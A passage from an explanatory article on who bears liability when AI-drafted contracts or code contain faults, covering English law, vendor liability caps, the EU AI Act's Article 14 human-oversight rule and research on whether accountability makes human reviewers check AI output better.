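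This may leave the customers without a claim when the programmer reviewed the code reasonably well. Reviewers miss silent defects often enough that missing one doesn't prove carelessness. The customers could argue that the company was careless in another way, such as by not testing whether only authorized people can open an invoice. Otherwise they need a contract that promises security, or a duty that a business can't pass on, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely.

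English law also makes producers of defective goods liable without proof of carelessness, but Whittaker reports that software by itself probably doesn't count as goods. The Law Commission plans to review this. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, though it mainly covers compensation to individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data.

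According to Whittaker, contracts will generally decide whether the company can pass the loss on to the business that sold it the AI system. In their standard business terms, AI vendors typically cover only one risk, a claim that the output infringes someone's copyright, and only on conditions. They usually exclude any promise that the output is correct, tell the customer to check it, and cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a company that pays £20 a month for each of ten programmers would recover at most £2,400, however much the leak cost. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit in standard terms, and a large customer may negotiate a higher one.

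The customers whose bills leaked never agreed to the vendor's terms, so those terms don't bind them, but they would have to prove that the vendor was negligent. Whittaker expects such claims to succeed more often against the developer of a narrowly targeted application than against the maker of a general-purpose model. A seller of contract-drafting software is therefore more exposed than the laboratory whose model it uses. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. A company that drops human review might then have a better argument against the vendor, but the vendor can counter that argument in advance by requiring review in the contract.

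Users of free software usually cannot claim compensation from anyone for a fault. Debian's new rule makes contributors responsible for the quality of AI-assisted work, but free-software licences normally exclude such claims.

### Does the EU's human oversight rule apply?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system (wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The Act also requires these companies to enable awareness of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), but that awareness doesn't give a lawyer any more time to read the contract.

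Ordinary contract drafting and coding almost certainly fall outside Article 14, because neither is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The closest legal entry covers AI systems that help a judicial authority to research the facts and the law and apply the law to the facts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61* sets out. A company lawyer who has AI draft a supply agreement isn't a judicial authority or working for one.

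A coding assistant isn't on the list either, but the program it helps to write may be. If a programmer uses it to build an AI system that ranks job applicants, Article 14 applies to the ranking system, because the list includes hiring. The company must design that system so that a recruiter can overrule it, but the article doesn't require anyone to read every line of the system's code.

The requirements don't apply yet, even to high-risk systems, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

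By then, someone will have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well people oversee AI. Regulators who settle for checklists will have the problem Williams found in New York, because they can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists but not that anyone would know when to press it.

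### Does responsibility make people check better?

The best-known experiments come from aviation. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students perform simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Students made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than the other students.

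This suggests that a law firm should hold its reviewers accountable for the accuracy of what they approve. A target for how many contracts they clear makes them accountable for speed.

Professional pilots responded differently in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and others. Telling them that they would have to account for their performance had no measurable effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The World Economic Forum puts error rates in the classic simulator studies at around 55%, even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the error. Professionals already know that they are responsible, so requiring another signature may do little to make them check more.

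Pilots and students could also check the aid against other cockpit instruments, but a lawyer has no instrument that shows a missing exception. Accountability can make her look harder, which should help most with faults she knows how to look for.

Legal liability is a weaker incentive than a researcher waiting in the next room, because most contract faults never come to light. Suppose an extra hour of review costs a firm £200 per contract and finds a missing exception in four contracts out of 100. If one in ten of those gaps would have led to a £200,000 loss, the hour saves clients £800 per contract on average. But if only one client in five would have recovered the money from the firm, the firm saves just £160. A firm that thought only about being sued would skip the hour. (These numbers are invented.)

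The law can discourage review. Mishcon de Reya notes that, under the Legal Statement, someone who reads an AI system's output before publication is more likely to count as the publisher of a libel in it. Avoiding review is risky too, since Whittaker says several defences won't be available for statements that no person reviewed.

A more serious objection is that the reviewer may have had no real chance to find the fault. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest an automated system takes the blame and so protects the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. A lawyer with four minutes per file, or a programmer whose review load has doubled, can sign for every draft without being able to check it. The World Economic Forum says that oversight "becomes a signature" when overseers can no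 longer do the work themselves.

Under English law, liability can extend beyond the person who signed, because an employer is liable for its staff's negligence. Gatehouse Chambers expects claims to focus increasingly on failures to supervise the technology. But the individual can still be disciplined, as happened in *Withers*, the Mississippi case with the hallucinated filings.

The World Economic Forum proposes that oversight rules should require evidence that a reviewer can override the system, not just that a reviewer is present. For contracts, a firm could give reviewers the client's instructions along with the draft, let them withhold approval without justifying the delay, and record how long they had for the review. It could also require the manager who sets the number of contracts per day to accept responsibility in writing for the faults that reviewers miss at that pace.
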